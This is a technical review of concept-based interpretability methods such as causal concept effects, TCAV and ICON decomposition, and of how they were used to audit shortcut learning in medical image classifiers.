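Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose changing the concept itself and measuring what happens to the output. They describe a dataset in which cars and bicycles often appear together. If editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures leaves the "bicycle" output virtually unchanged, the classifier does not rely on cars, however strong the correlation. They define the causal concept effect as

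CaCE = E[*f* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f* | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f* is the classifier's output, usually a class probability, and E is the average over pictures. The term do(*C* = 1) means making the concept present while leaving everything else in the scene as it was. Without the "do", the formula becomes

E[*f* | *C* = 1] − E[*f* | *C* = 0]

which compares pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't. For the model that reads only the savannah, this second difference is 1, because every striped picture shows savannah. The causal effect of stripes is 0.

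The causal effect is an average, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If a concept raises the output by 0.5 on half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, its causal effect is zero, even though the model uses it.

In the first experiment, a network had to classify drawings of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. Goyal and colleagues generated the pictures themselves, so they could redraw each test picture with the bar in the other colour and compute the causal effect of colour exactly. When both colours were equally common in each class, the effect was zero, and they report that TCAV also gave colour no importance. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Given enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, so the causal effect was again zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

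Such errors can occur even without correlation in the data. In the earlier experiment with bars, TCAV showed an effect of colour although the bars' colour was unrelated to their orientation.

Goyal and colleagues extended the comparison to networks that do use the concept to some degree. In one task, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, at the same size and in the same place. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks ignored the object. In another task, networks classified photographs of celebrities as women or men, and the concept was blonde hair. Each row of the table describes a network trained on data with a different imbalance.

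| Task and concept | Share of each class with the concept | Effect of changing the concept | Estimate from generated pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical bar, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
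| | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Woman or man, blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Nobody can compute the exact effect for the celebrity photographs. The third column there comes from StarGAN, an existing face-editing program, so those rows only show that two generators agree.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of concepts that correlate with the class. However, the causal effect is a change in probability, while a TCAV score is a share of pictures with 0.5 as its neutral value, so the two are on different scales. Within each task, TCAV ranks the networks in the same order as the causal effect does. Ranking them by the imbalance in their training data gives the same order, so this agreement doesn't show which of the two TCAV follows. The bars are a better test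 because they separate the imbalance from the effect. The network trained on the 90% and 10% split ignored colour but had a TCAV score of 1.0. The one trained on the less lopsided split of 99% and 50% used colour, with an effect of 0.39, but scored slightly lower, at 0.96.

Comparing pictures with and without the concept has the same weakness. For the first network in the table, this comparison gives 0.21, although recolouring the bars had no effect. A perfect classifier that ignores colour would score 0.20, because 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones.

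A fourth task used handwritten digits in 13 colours, and each digit tended to have its own colour. The causal effect of colour ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, out of a maximum of 0.2, depending on how strong this tendency was. The estimates from generated pictures were within about 0.003 of the true values. The simple comparison gave 0.118 to 0.154, and the TCAV figures were similar. A very deep network was more affected by colour than a small one trained on the same digits.

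### Changing one concept and nothing else

The estimates in the fourth column come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that Goyal and colleagues trained on the classifier's training data. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a picture, given a class and a concept label. To estimate the causal effect, they drew a random list and decoded it twice, once with the concept label on and once with it off. They averaged the difference in the classifier's output over many pairs.

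A second version of the method works for individual photographs. It encodes a real picture, decodes it with the concept label reversed, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two pictures. For example, Goyal and colleagues trained a network on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one photograph of a person with glasses, the probability of "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the decoder removed the glasses. This version was much less accurate on the bars, where it gave 0.30 instead of 0.58 and 0.04 instead of 0.39, possibly because it compares a real picture with a generated one, whose flaws can affect the result.

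Because the generator learns from the same data as the classifier, it can learn the same correlations. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it might draw a car when asked for a bicycle. In the savannah example, if stripes and savannah always appeared together in the training data, the generator would add both. Stripes would then appear to have a causal effect of 1 on the model that uses only the savannah, the same error the CAV makes. Even the most unbalanced datasets in the table contained a few exceptions from which the generator could learn to tell the concepts apart.

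They suggest two checks. Using the class itself as the concept should produce a large effect, and using a random label unrelated to the picture should produce none. On the digits, the effects were 0.152 (out of 0.2) and 0.003, so the generator passed. Failing would be a strong sign of error, but passing is only weak evidence against confounding, because a random label has no accompanying feature that the generator could add by mistake. A more relevant check would be to run a separate savannah detector on the generated pairs, which should differ only in their stripes, and see whether its output changes.

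It is also not always clear what "everything else" should include. The definition assumes that one can change a concept while leaving all the others alone, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other. In the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, making a person in a photograph no longer young also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, because their causal model treats both as consequences of age. Letting these consequences change measures something different from holding them fixed. Suppose a classifier uses only hair colour. Its output changes if the face is aged and the hair turns grey, but not if the face is aged and the hair stays the same. The first result is the total effect of age on the output. The second, which an analyst looking for shortcuts usually needs, shows that the classifier doesn't use signs of age in the face.

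Newer image generators produce more convincing edits but do not remove this ambiguity. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator with a built-in classifier and a layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. The generator adjusts the relevant parts of the image while "respecting feature correlations". That probably makes the images more realistic, but if stripes and savannah are correlated, an edit to the stripes could also change the savannah.

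Cruder edits, such as blanking out or pasting in part of a picture, give close control over what changes, but Yeh and colleagues note that such edits can produce pictures unlike any in the data. They also describe a test that needs no editing, from the work that introduced the pasted-object pictures. Researchers train one network to name the object and another to name the scene in the same pictures. A sound concept score for the object should be higher in the first network.

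In text, people can make the edits themselves. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), online workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed, such as the food or the service. *CEBaB* then compared the change in a sentiment classifier's output with the change each explanation method predicted. Most methods, including TCAV, did no better than a simple baseline that replaced the rewritten review with a different real one with the same combination of aspects. The comparison put TCAV at a disadvantage, because the baseline was given the direction of the change and TCAV was not. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used the same reviews to test probes for good service, trained on data in which good service usually came with good food. Among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, rewriting only the comments about food shifted the service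 score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in one language model, and by 25% to 63% in another. Training on reviews in which service and food were unrelated removed most of this effect. The results show that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a probe also responds to an accompanying concept, but they don't show which concepts the language model itself uses.

### How ICON divides up a layer

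For many concepts, nobody can make a reliable edit. It would be hard, for example, to change a patient's income in a brain scan. ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), a method from August 2026, needs only labelled pictures. A probe or a CAV tests one concept at a time, so it cannot show that savannah would account for a layer's activations better than stripes do. *ICON decomposition* analyses all the labelled concepts together and measures how much each one explains of the layer's variance, which is how much the activations differ from picture to picture.

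The analyst needs an auditing dataset, a set of pictures outside the training data, each labeled for every concept and for the outcome (the correct answer). ICON first rescales each activation and label to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then takes four steps.

1. It forms a weighted sum of the activations, *h* = *Hu*, and a weighted sum of the labels, *Cv*. *H* and *C* are the tables of activations and labels, and *u* and *v* are lists of weights of length 1. ICON chooses the weights that give the two sums the largest possible covariance. This is the first component of a standard technique called partial least squares.
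2. It subtracts what this component accounts for from both tables and looks for the next component in the remainder. It stops when a new component would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and labels.
3. It calculates the share of the layer's variance that the labels explain through each component. This is the variance the component accounts for, times the fraction of *h* that all the labels together can predict, divided by the layer's total variance.
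4. It divides each component's share among the labels. The label with the largest weight in *v* comes first and gets credit for everything it can predict about *h*. The label with the next largest weight gets credit only for what it adds, and so on.

A concept's importance is the sum of its credit over all components. The variance left over is the unexplained share, and the importances and the unexplained share sum to 1. A large unexplained share can mean that the list lacks a concept or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a way that weighted sums do not capture, and ICON doesn't distinguish between the two.

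Suppose the "layer" is a single number that equals the strength of savannah, and stripes and savannah have a correlation of 0.8 in the auditing dataset. The weights in *v* are proportional to 0.8 for stripes and 1 for savannah. Savannah comes first and predicts the number perfectly, so it gets 100% of the credit, leaving none for stripes. If stripes were considered alone, they would get credit for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance.

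This works only if someone has labelled the savannah. Without that label, ICON would give stripes 64% and leave 36% unexplained. The unexplained share would be a sign that something is missing, but stripes would still look like the main concept. The method also needs some pictures that show one concept without the other. If stripes and savannah always occur together, as in the example at the start, their labels are identical and no calculation can separate them.

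Assigning all the shared variance to the first label is a convention chosen to reduce false alarms, but it can hide a concept the model uses. Suppose a logit equals 0.45 times one variable plus 0.55 times another, again with a correlation of 0.8. ICON would assign 92% of the variance to the second variable and 8% to the first. Swapping the two weights would reverse these shares. For the original weights, Shapley *R*², an older method that averages over both possible orders, would assign 52% to the second variable and 48% to the first.

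This matters most when the second variable is the outcome. ICON includes the outcome among the labels to stand in for genuine signs of disease that nobody has labelled. A shortcut that tends to occur with the disease could therefore get only 8% of the credit, even with a weight of 0.45.

### A simulation with known answers

To test ICON where the right answer is known, the team used ToyBrains, a program that draws small pictures of coloured shapes. The program sets 16 attributes of each picture, such as the position or colour of a shape. Only 15 of the 100 labelled concepts influenced the pictures, and two of those also influenced the outcome that the networks had to predict, as a shortcut would. Another 60 concepts did not influence the pictures but correlated with one of the 15, at 0.2 to 0.6.

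The team trained 90 networks, which reached an average accuracy of about 76%. For each layer, they defined a concept's true importance as the share of the layer's variance that results from varying the concept in the simulation. The 85 concepts with no influence on the pictures have a true importance of zero. Each method used 500 labelled pictures and 30 of the concepts.

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares. An error of 0.34 means 34% of the credit went to the wrong variables. The table compares ICON with the best of seven other methods at each of the last three layers. The seven included linear probes and both kinds of CAV.

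| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's advantage comes mainly from ignoring concepts that only correlate with something in the picture. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to such concepts increased 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned to them hardly changed. ICON was also more accurate with long lists of concepts. With all 100 concepts, its error in the last layer before the logit was about 0.20, compared with 0.40 to 0.85 for the other methods.

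The comparison with probes and CAVs is not entirely fair, because the true importance in this experiment is a share of variance and their scores are not. The team acknowledges that this difference in scale explains some of the error of probes and CAVs. Statistical methods that also estimate variance are a fairer comparison, and they included the best alternative to ICON in each of the three layers. One of them, partial *R*², credits a concept only with the variance that no other label can explain. In the last layer before the logit, partial *R*² needed about 5,000 pictures to match ICON's accuracy, whereas ICON's error levelled off at about 250. At the logit, partial *R*² was already slightly more accurate than ICON with 500. ICON's main advantage over ordinary regression therefore seems to be that it needs fewer labelled pictures, which is valuable in medicine.

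The simulation also shows that a concept can account for much of a layer's variance but have little effect on the output. Thirteen concepts were visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the outcome. Together they had 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the logit, but only 1% to 2% at the logit. Even a perfect estimate for the earlier layer would therefore have assigned most of the importance to concepts that hardly affect the output. For example, a layer might have ten activations, nine that follow stripes and one that follows savannah. If the logit depends only on the savannah activation, stripes account for 90% of the layer's variance but have no effect on the output.

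*ICON decomposition* recommends following a concept through several layers to see whether it persists to the logit, which the method's common scale makes possible. This is more informative than a score for one layer. The paper acknowledges that the result is still observational and advises confirming any suspicious concept with a separate test.

### A microscope that the model never saw

A second experiment used real photographs of skin lesions from the public ISIC 2019 collection. The team removed all pictures with a visible microscope lens, then trained ten VGG-16 networks with an artificial lens inserted into 0%, 10%, and so on up to 90% of the melanoma training pictures. To measure how much each network relied on the lens, they compared its accuracy on test pictures with and without artificial lenses. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with lenses in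 10% of the melanoma pictures to 7.0 points for the one trained with lenses in 90%.

Across all ten networks, audited with the same pictures, ICON's importance score for the lens at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. The score is the lens's share among 18 labels, nine for kinds of artifact and nine for diagnoses. The network that scored 43% gained only 7 points of accuracy from the lens, so the score should not be read as the share of decisions that depend on it. ICON found the lens in the early layers of both the clean network and the one trained with 40%. In the last few layers, the lens disappeared from the clean network but remained prominent in the other.

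The team then audited the clean network, whose training images had contained no lenses, for the lens concept. They varied how often the lens appeared in the auditing dataset's melanoma pictures, so that the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's share of the credit under ICON stayed below 1% in the last two layers at every correlation. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%, about twice an equal share among 18 labels. This is expected, because when nearly every melanoma picture contains a lens and few others do, a probe can predict the lens by recognising melanoma. The scores from both kinds of CAV fluctuated but stayed high.

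A similar test used a timestamp that appeared only with the lens. The network under audit had learned to use the lens, but its training images contained no timestamps. ICON again stayed below 1%. Pattern CAVs gave the timestamp about 9%, and classifier CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, varying widely even between similar auditing datasets.

These percentages are shares of the variance that the labels explained, which was about 20% or less of the total in every hidden layer. The "less than 1%" in the layer before the logits therefore means less than 1% of that explained variance.

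ICON's convention also makes the test easy to pass when the correlation is high. In the earlier example with weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the weaker variable would get only about 2% of the credit at a correlation of 0.94, so a very low score there is weak evidence that the network ignores the lens. At a correlation of 0.30, the weaker variable would get 28%, so ICON's low score there is much better evidence.

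The correct answer of zero is an assumption. A network trained on pictures without a lens cannot have learned to associate it with melanoma, but a large unfamiliar shape could still push its output towards a particular diagnosis. The team inserted the lens with a program, so they could have checked this by adding it to each test picture and recording the change in the clean network's logits.

ICON's developers also designed all of these tests. Two of them, Pahde and Dreyer, had worked on pattern CAVs, so unfamiliarity with that method is unlikely to have skewed the comparison. But the simulation and the inserted artifacts both provide an unusually complete list of concepts. An analyst auditing a hospital's model, or one of the brain-scan models to which the team also applied ICON, cannot be sure that the important concept has a label.

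## Audits of medical image models

Someone auditing a real medical model doesn't know the right answer in advance, as they would with an inserted lens or coloured bar, so the scores need some other check. Researchers have compared the scores with what doctors expect, retrained the model on different data, tested it on selected groups of patients, and edited images, though some of these checks are much more convincing than others.

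### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors choose a grade by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. The typical signs vary by grade, so the team could compare the TCAV scores for each grade with the signs doctors associate with it.

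For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign they don't associate with it. For grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as expected, but also for a category of aneurysms labelled HMA, more typical of grade 2. The network often misclassified grade 1 patients as grade 2. The doctor advising the team said she would like to make the network give HMA less weight for grade 1.

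The high HMA score is only weak evidence that HMA explains the over-grading. A high score means that a small step towards HMA usually raises the grade 1 logit, which alone would make the network less likely to answer "grade 2". HMA could explain the over-grading only if it raised the grade 2 logit by more, and the team did not report that comparison. They also did not retrain the network or remove the aneurysms from a photograph to see whether the grade changed.

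The agreement at grade 4 is also weak evidence, because signs of advanced disease often occur together and a network that used only one of them could still have high scores for the rest. Even a sign that doctors accept can be a shortcut. Laser scars are typical of advanced disease, but they come from treatment, so a network that relied on them would match medical practice and still miss untreated patients.

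### Filters in chest X-ray models

*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) applied Network Dissection to networks that analyze chest X-rays. The concepts came from two public datasets in which people had marked diseases, parts of the lungs and medical equipment.

Khakzar and colleagues trained two versions of a network to recognise diseases, some of which were rare in the training data. Training for the second version gave more weight to the rare positive cases. The number of detectors rose from 65 to 100, and the number for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, tripled. Khakzar and colleagues describe the second network as more interpretable, but its diagnostic performance, measured by AUC and F1, didn't improve. Auditors therefore can't assume that a network with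 more detectors will diagnose better.

Another network learned only to separate healthy X-rays from unhealthy ones. Without the extra weighting, most of its detectors matched an enlarged heart or the area around the heart, and the team inferred that an enlarged heart is an easy signal to learn. However, a filter that responds to all hearts could also get the label "enlarged heart". The team's version of the IoU includes only images that contain the disease, and the box marking an enlarged heart surrounds the heart, which is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray. Running the filter on healthy X-rays would show whether it responds to the enlargement.

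The team also examined networks trained to predict COVID-19 severity without any disease labels. They applied integrated gradients to each filter's activations, with zero as the baseline, to connect filters with the output. In the severe cases they show, the filter that contributed most was labeled "consolidation". This is better evidence than a match alone because it involves the output, but it still depends on the label being right. The team did not switch these filters off to see whether the severity score fell, and in particular whether it fell more for lungs with consolidation than for others.

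### A binge-drinking classifier that relied on sex

*ICON decomposition* includes an audit that led to retraining. The audit used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older volunteers. The network had to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from those who reported never doing so. Earlier research had found that brain scans could predict binge drinking in adolescents, and the team wanted to know whether this was also true of older people. The network reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

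The team supplied 30 concepts, including blood pressure, income and scanner settings, along with the outcome, binge drinking. Under ICON, the share of variance explained by sex grew from the earliest layer to the logit, where it was larger than that of any other concept. Binge drinking itself explained almost no additional variance. Linear probes also ranked sex high, but they assigned importance to the outcome, body mass index and a history of addiction too, which left open whether the network had also learned a genuine sign of binge drinking.

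To check, the team trained the same kind of network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing disappeared. In the original sample, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If both sexes and both drinking groups were equally common, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, and the original network did no better than that.

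This is good evidence that the 60% came mostly from sex, but the retrained network is not the one under audit. Testing the original network separately on men and on women would have been more direct. The remaining 3.3 points could also reflect a weak but real sign of binge drinking, although each test set had only about 1,200 people, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. Both methods ranked sex high, so either could have prompted the retraining. The result favours ICON mainly because ICON also implied that little else would be left.

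A second architecture trained on the original sample gave the same dominance of sex, which suggests that the shortcut came from the data.

### Settling a disagreement about brain age

The other audit in *ICON decomposition* concerns a network that estimates age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the brain-age gap, the difference between this estimate and a person's actual age, reflects faster ageing caused by disease. If the estimate depended on the scanner or the person's income, the gap would partly reflect those factors.

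ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the final estimate to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts, and left about 22% unexplained. Linear probes ranked many concepts high, with age first and employment status second. But older people are more often retired, so a probe could predict employment status from a perfect estimate of age alone.

To settle the disagreement, the team applied two tests to each method's five highest-ranked concepts other than age, eight distinct concepts in all.

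The first test compares two groups of people with the same age distribution. In one group, the concept keeps its natural correlation with age. In the other, the team selected people to remove this correlation, for instance by including equal numbers of people with high and low blood pressure at every age. If the network uses blood pressure as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the second group. The test doesn't require retraining the network or altering any scans.

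The second test checks whether the network's estimate depends on a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. One model predicts the estimate from those eight variables, and another predicts the concept from them. If the two models' errors are correlated, the estimate contains information about the concept that the eight variables do not account for.

| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error, first test (years) | Largest p-value, second test |
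|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.4% | 0.001 | not possible | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
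| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not possible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.069 years, or about 25 days. The first test could not be run for employment status because, among other gaps, the youngest age groups contained no retired people. The test is also not very informative for a concept that barely correlates with age, because the two groups then hardly differ.

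The second test found a dependence for three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. The match is slightly less impressive because reaction time was also in the probes' top five and blood pressure only narrowly missed the threshold (0.0065 against 0.00625). Still, neither test supported a dependence on employment status, sex or income, which only the probes had ranked high. The probes' ranking therefore seems to have mostly reflected correlation with age.

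The brain-age gap depends largely on the part of the estimate that does not follow age, which is roughly 23% of the variance. The 30 concepts explained less than one of those 23 percentage points. The rest could come from disease, harmless differences in anatomy, or an unlabelled artifact, so the audit does not show that the gap measures disease.

### Searching thousands of concepts in multimodal models

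Each of these audits used a short list of concepts chosen in advance. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead searched up to 20,000 common English words, plus medical terms. They studied OpenFlamingo, a family of openly available models that take images and text and produce text. The models' main task was to complete a sentence about a skin photograph with "benign" or "malignant".

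A CLIP-type model gives each photograph a concept label for each word, equal to the cosine similarity between the image and the word. Because the labels are continuous, the CAV comes from a regression that predicts a word's labels from the multimodal model's activations at the end of the prompt. The concept's score is the average of ∇*S* · *v* over all photographs, where *v* is the CAV and *S* is the log-probability of the answer "malignant". Unlike a TCAV score, this average reflects the size of each sensitivity. The team repeats the procedure on resampled sets of photographs and keeps the concepts whose average differs significantly from zero after correcting for the number of words tested.

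Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on drawings of simple shapes, using models they had trained to depend on particular features to different degrees. The scores tracked the measured effects for six of eight pairs of features, such as red and green, but not for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom). In a harder test, one feature tended to appear with the negative label in the training images but with the positive label in the probe images. The method gave this feature the correct negative sign in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates CLIP labels with the model's answers.

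The audit of skin photographs set out to explain why one OpenFlamingo model became better at judging lesions on dark skin but worse on light skin when the prompt included labelled example photographs. The concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) were among those that raised the score for "malignant". At least one of the two was significant in every setting except light skin with examples in the prompt. The photographs that best matched these words showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding.

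The team therefore predicted that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" for dark skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but for light skin only when it included none. They generated pictures of plain skin, drew four purple dots on each, and found this pattern.

In a second OpenFlamingo model, words such as "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the score for "malignant". The matching photographs showed faces, necks and scalps. Generated pictures with a face or scalp in the background also got a lower probability of "malignant" than pictures of plain skin.

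These edits are stronger evidence than the rankings, but the generated pictures contained no lesions, although the paper's discussion refers to "identical lesions". A model might therefore mistake a purple dot on otherwise plain skin for a lesion, which could also raise the probability of "malignant". That mistake would not easily explain why the effect disappeared only in the one setting the team had predicted. Adding ink beside real lesions would test the shortcut more directly and show how much it affects actual diagnoses.

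The other weakness is that the team measured the probability of "malignant" without comparing it with that of "benign". Suppose an edit raises "malignant" from 0.2 to 0.3 and "benign" from 0.4 to 0.6, while the probabilities of other words fall. The measured score rises, but "benign" is still twice as likely as "malignant".

For chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the top concepts for the answer "abnormal", and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Relying on these would be a shortcut like relying on biopsy ink, since both show that a doctor was already concerned. Here the team looked at the matching images but did not edit them, so the finding is still a hypothesis.

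### Correcting a shortcut

An analyst can also test an audit by trying to remove the shortcut it found. If the audit is right and the correction works, the model should improve on patients for whom the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods, two of which use CAVs, with little data and a very strong correlation between shortcut and class.

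P-ClArC changes the activations *a* of every picture to

*a* − (*v* · *a*)*v* + (*v* · *z*)*v*

where *v* is the CAV of the shortcut and *z* is the mean activation of pictures without it. If a picture's activations extend 3 units along an "ink" CAV and the ink-free average is 0.5, the method moves them back by 2.5 units. Every picture then has the same value along the CAV, so the later layers cannot use it to tell the classes apart. RR-ClArC instead trains the model further with the kind of sensitivity penalty that Pahde and colleagues used against timestamps.

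Both methods depend on the CAV pointing at the shortcut. If it partly points at the disease, they may also remove useful information. Delzer and Bender therefore compute the CAV from pictures of a single class, so that it does not reflect the difference between classes. Another problem is that P-ClArC changes pictures of every class, although a shortcut for one class can be legitimate evidence for another. RR-ClArC can restrict the penalty to chosen classes.

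In the study, explanation-based methods, including both CAV methods, generally did better than two established methods that rebalance the training data or give more weight to groups with high error. A third explanation-based method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, gave the most consistent improvements. It edits images until the model changes its answer, has an expert or a trusted model check whether the true class has also changed, and trains the original model on the edits that fooled it. Bender also co-developed this method, so other researchers still need to confirm its top ranking.

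All the methods except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation need labels showing which training pictures contain the shortcut. Without these labels, an analyst can group the model's heatmaps by similarity and look for a group that centres on the shortcut. Delzer and Bender found that this works poorly when the features are complex or when few pictures break the correlation between the shortcut and the class.

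The same shortage makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If 98% of 200 validation pictures follow the shortcut, a model that uses nothing else will be right on 196 of them, and its overall accuracy will look excellent. Only the other four pictures can reveal the problem, and each one changes the accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. A correction may therefore seem to fail because the audit was wrong, because the CAV missed the shortcut, or because there were too few pictures to measure an improvement.

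### How much a check adds

A check is more informative the less likely its result would be if the audit were wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks a network is equally likely to use or not use a certain clinical sign. Suppose also that the sign would score high 90% of the time if the network uses it, and still 70% of the time if it doesn't, because the sign accompanies the disease. A high score then raises the probability of use only from 50% to 56%. If removing the sign from the image would change the output in 90% of the cases where the network uses it and 10% of those where it doesn't, a change raises the probability from 50% to 90%. The percentages are invented, but the first pair is realistic for a sign that doctors expect, since such signs usually accompany the disease.

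A prediction made before the test is stronger evidence than an explanation made after it, especially if the prediction includes a case where nothing should happen, as the one about ink did. An edit should also have a control, such as a mark of the same size in another colour, because any unusual change to a picture may affect the output. Retraining on balanced data is useful when nobody can edit the concept convincingly, but it mainly shows what a network can learn from the data. The analyst has to test the audited network itself to find out whether it relies on the concept, using edited images or patients in whom the concept and the disease do not go together.
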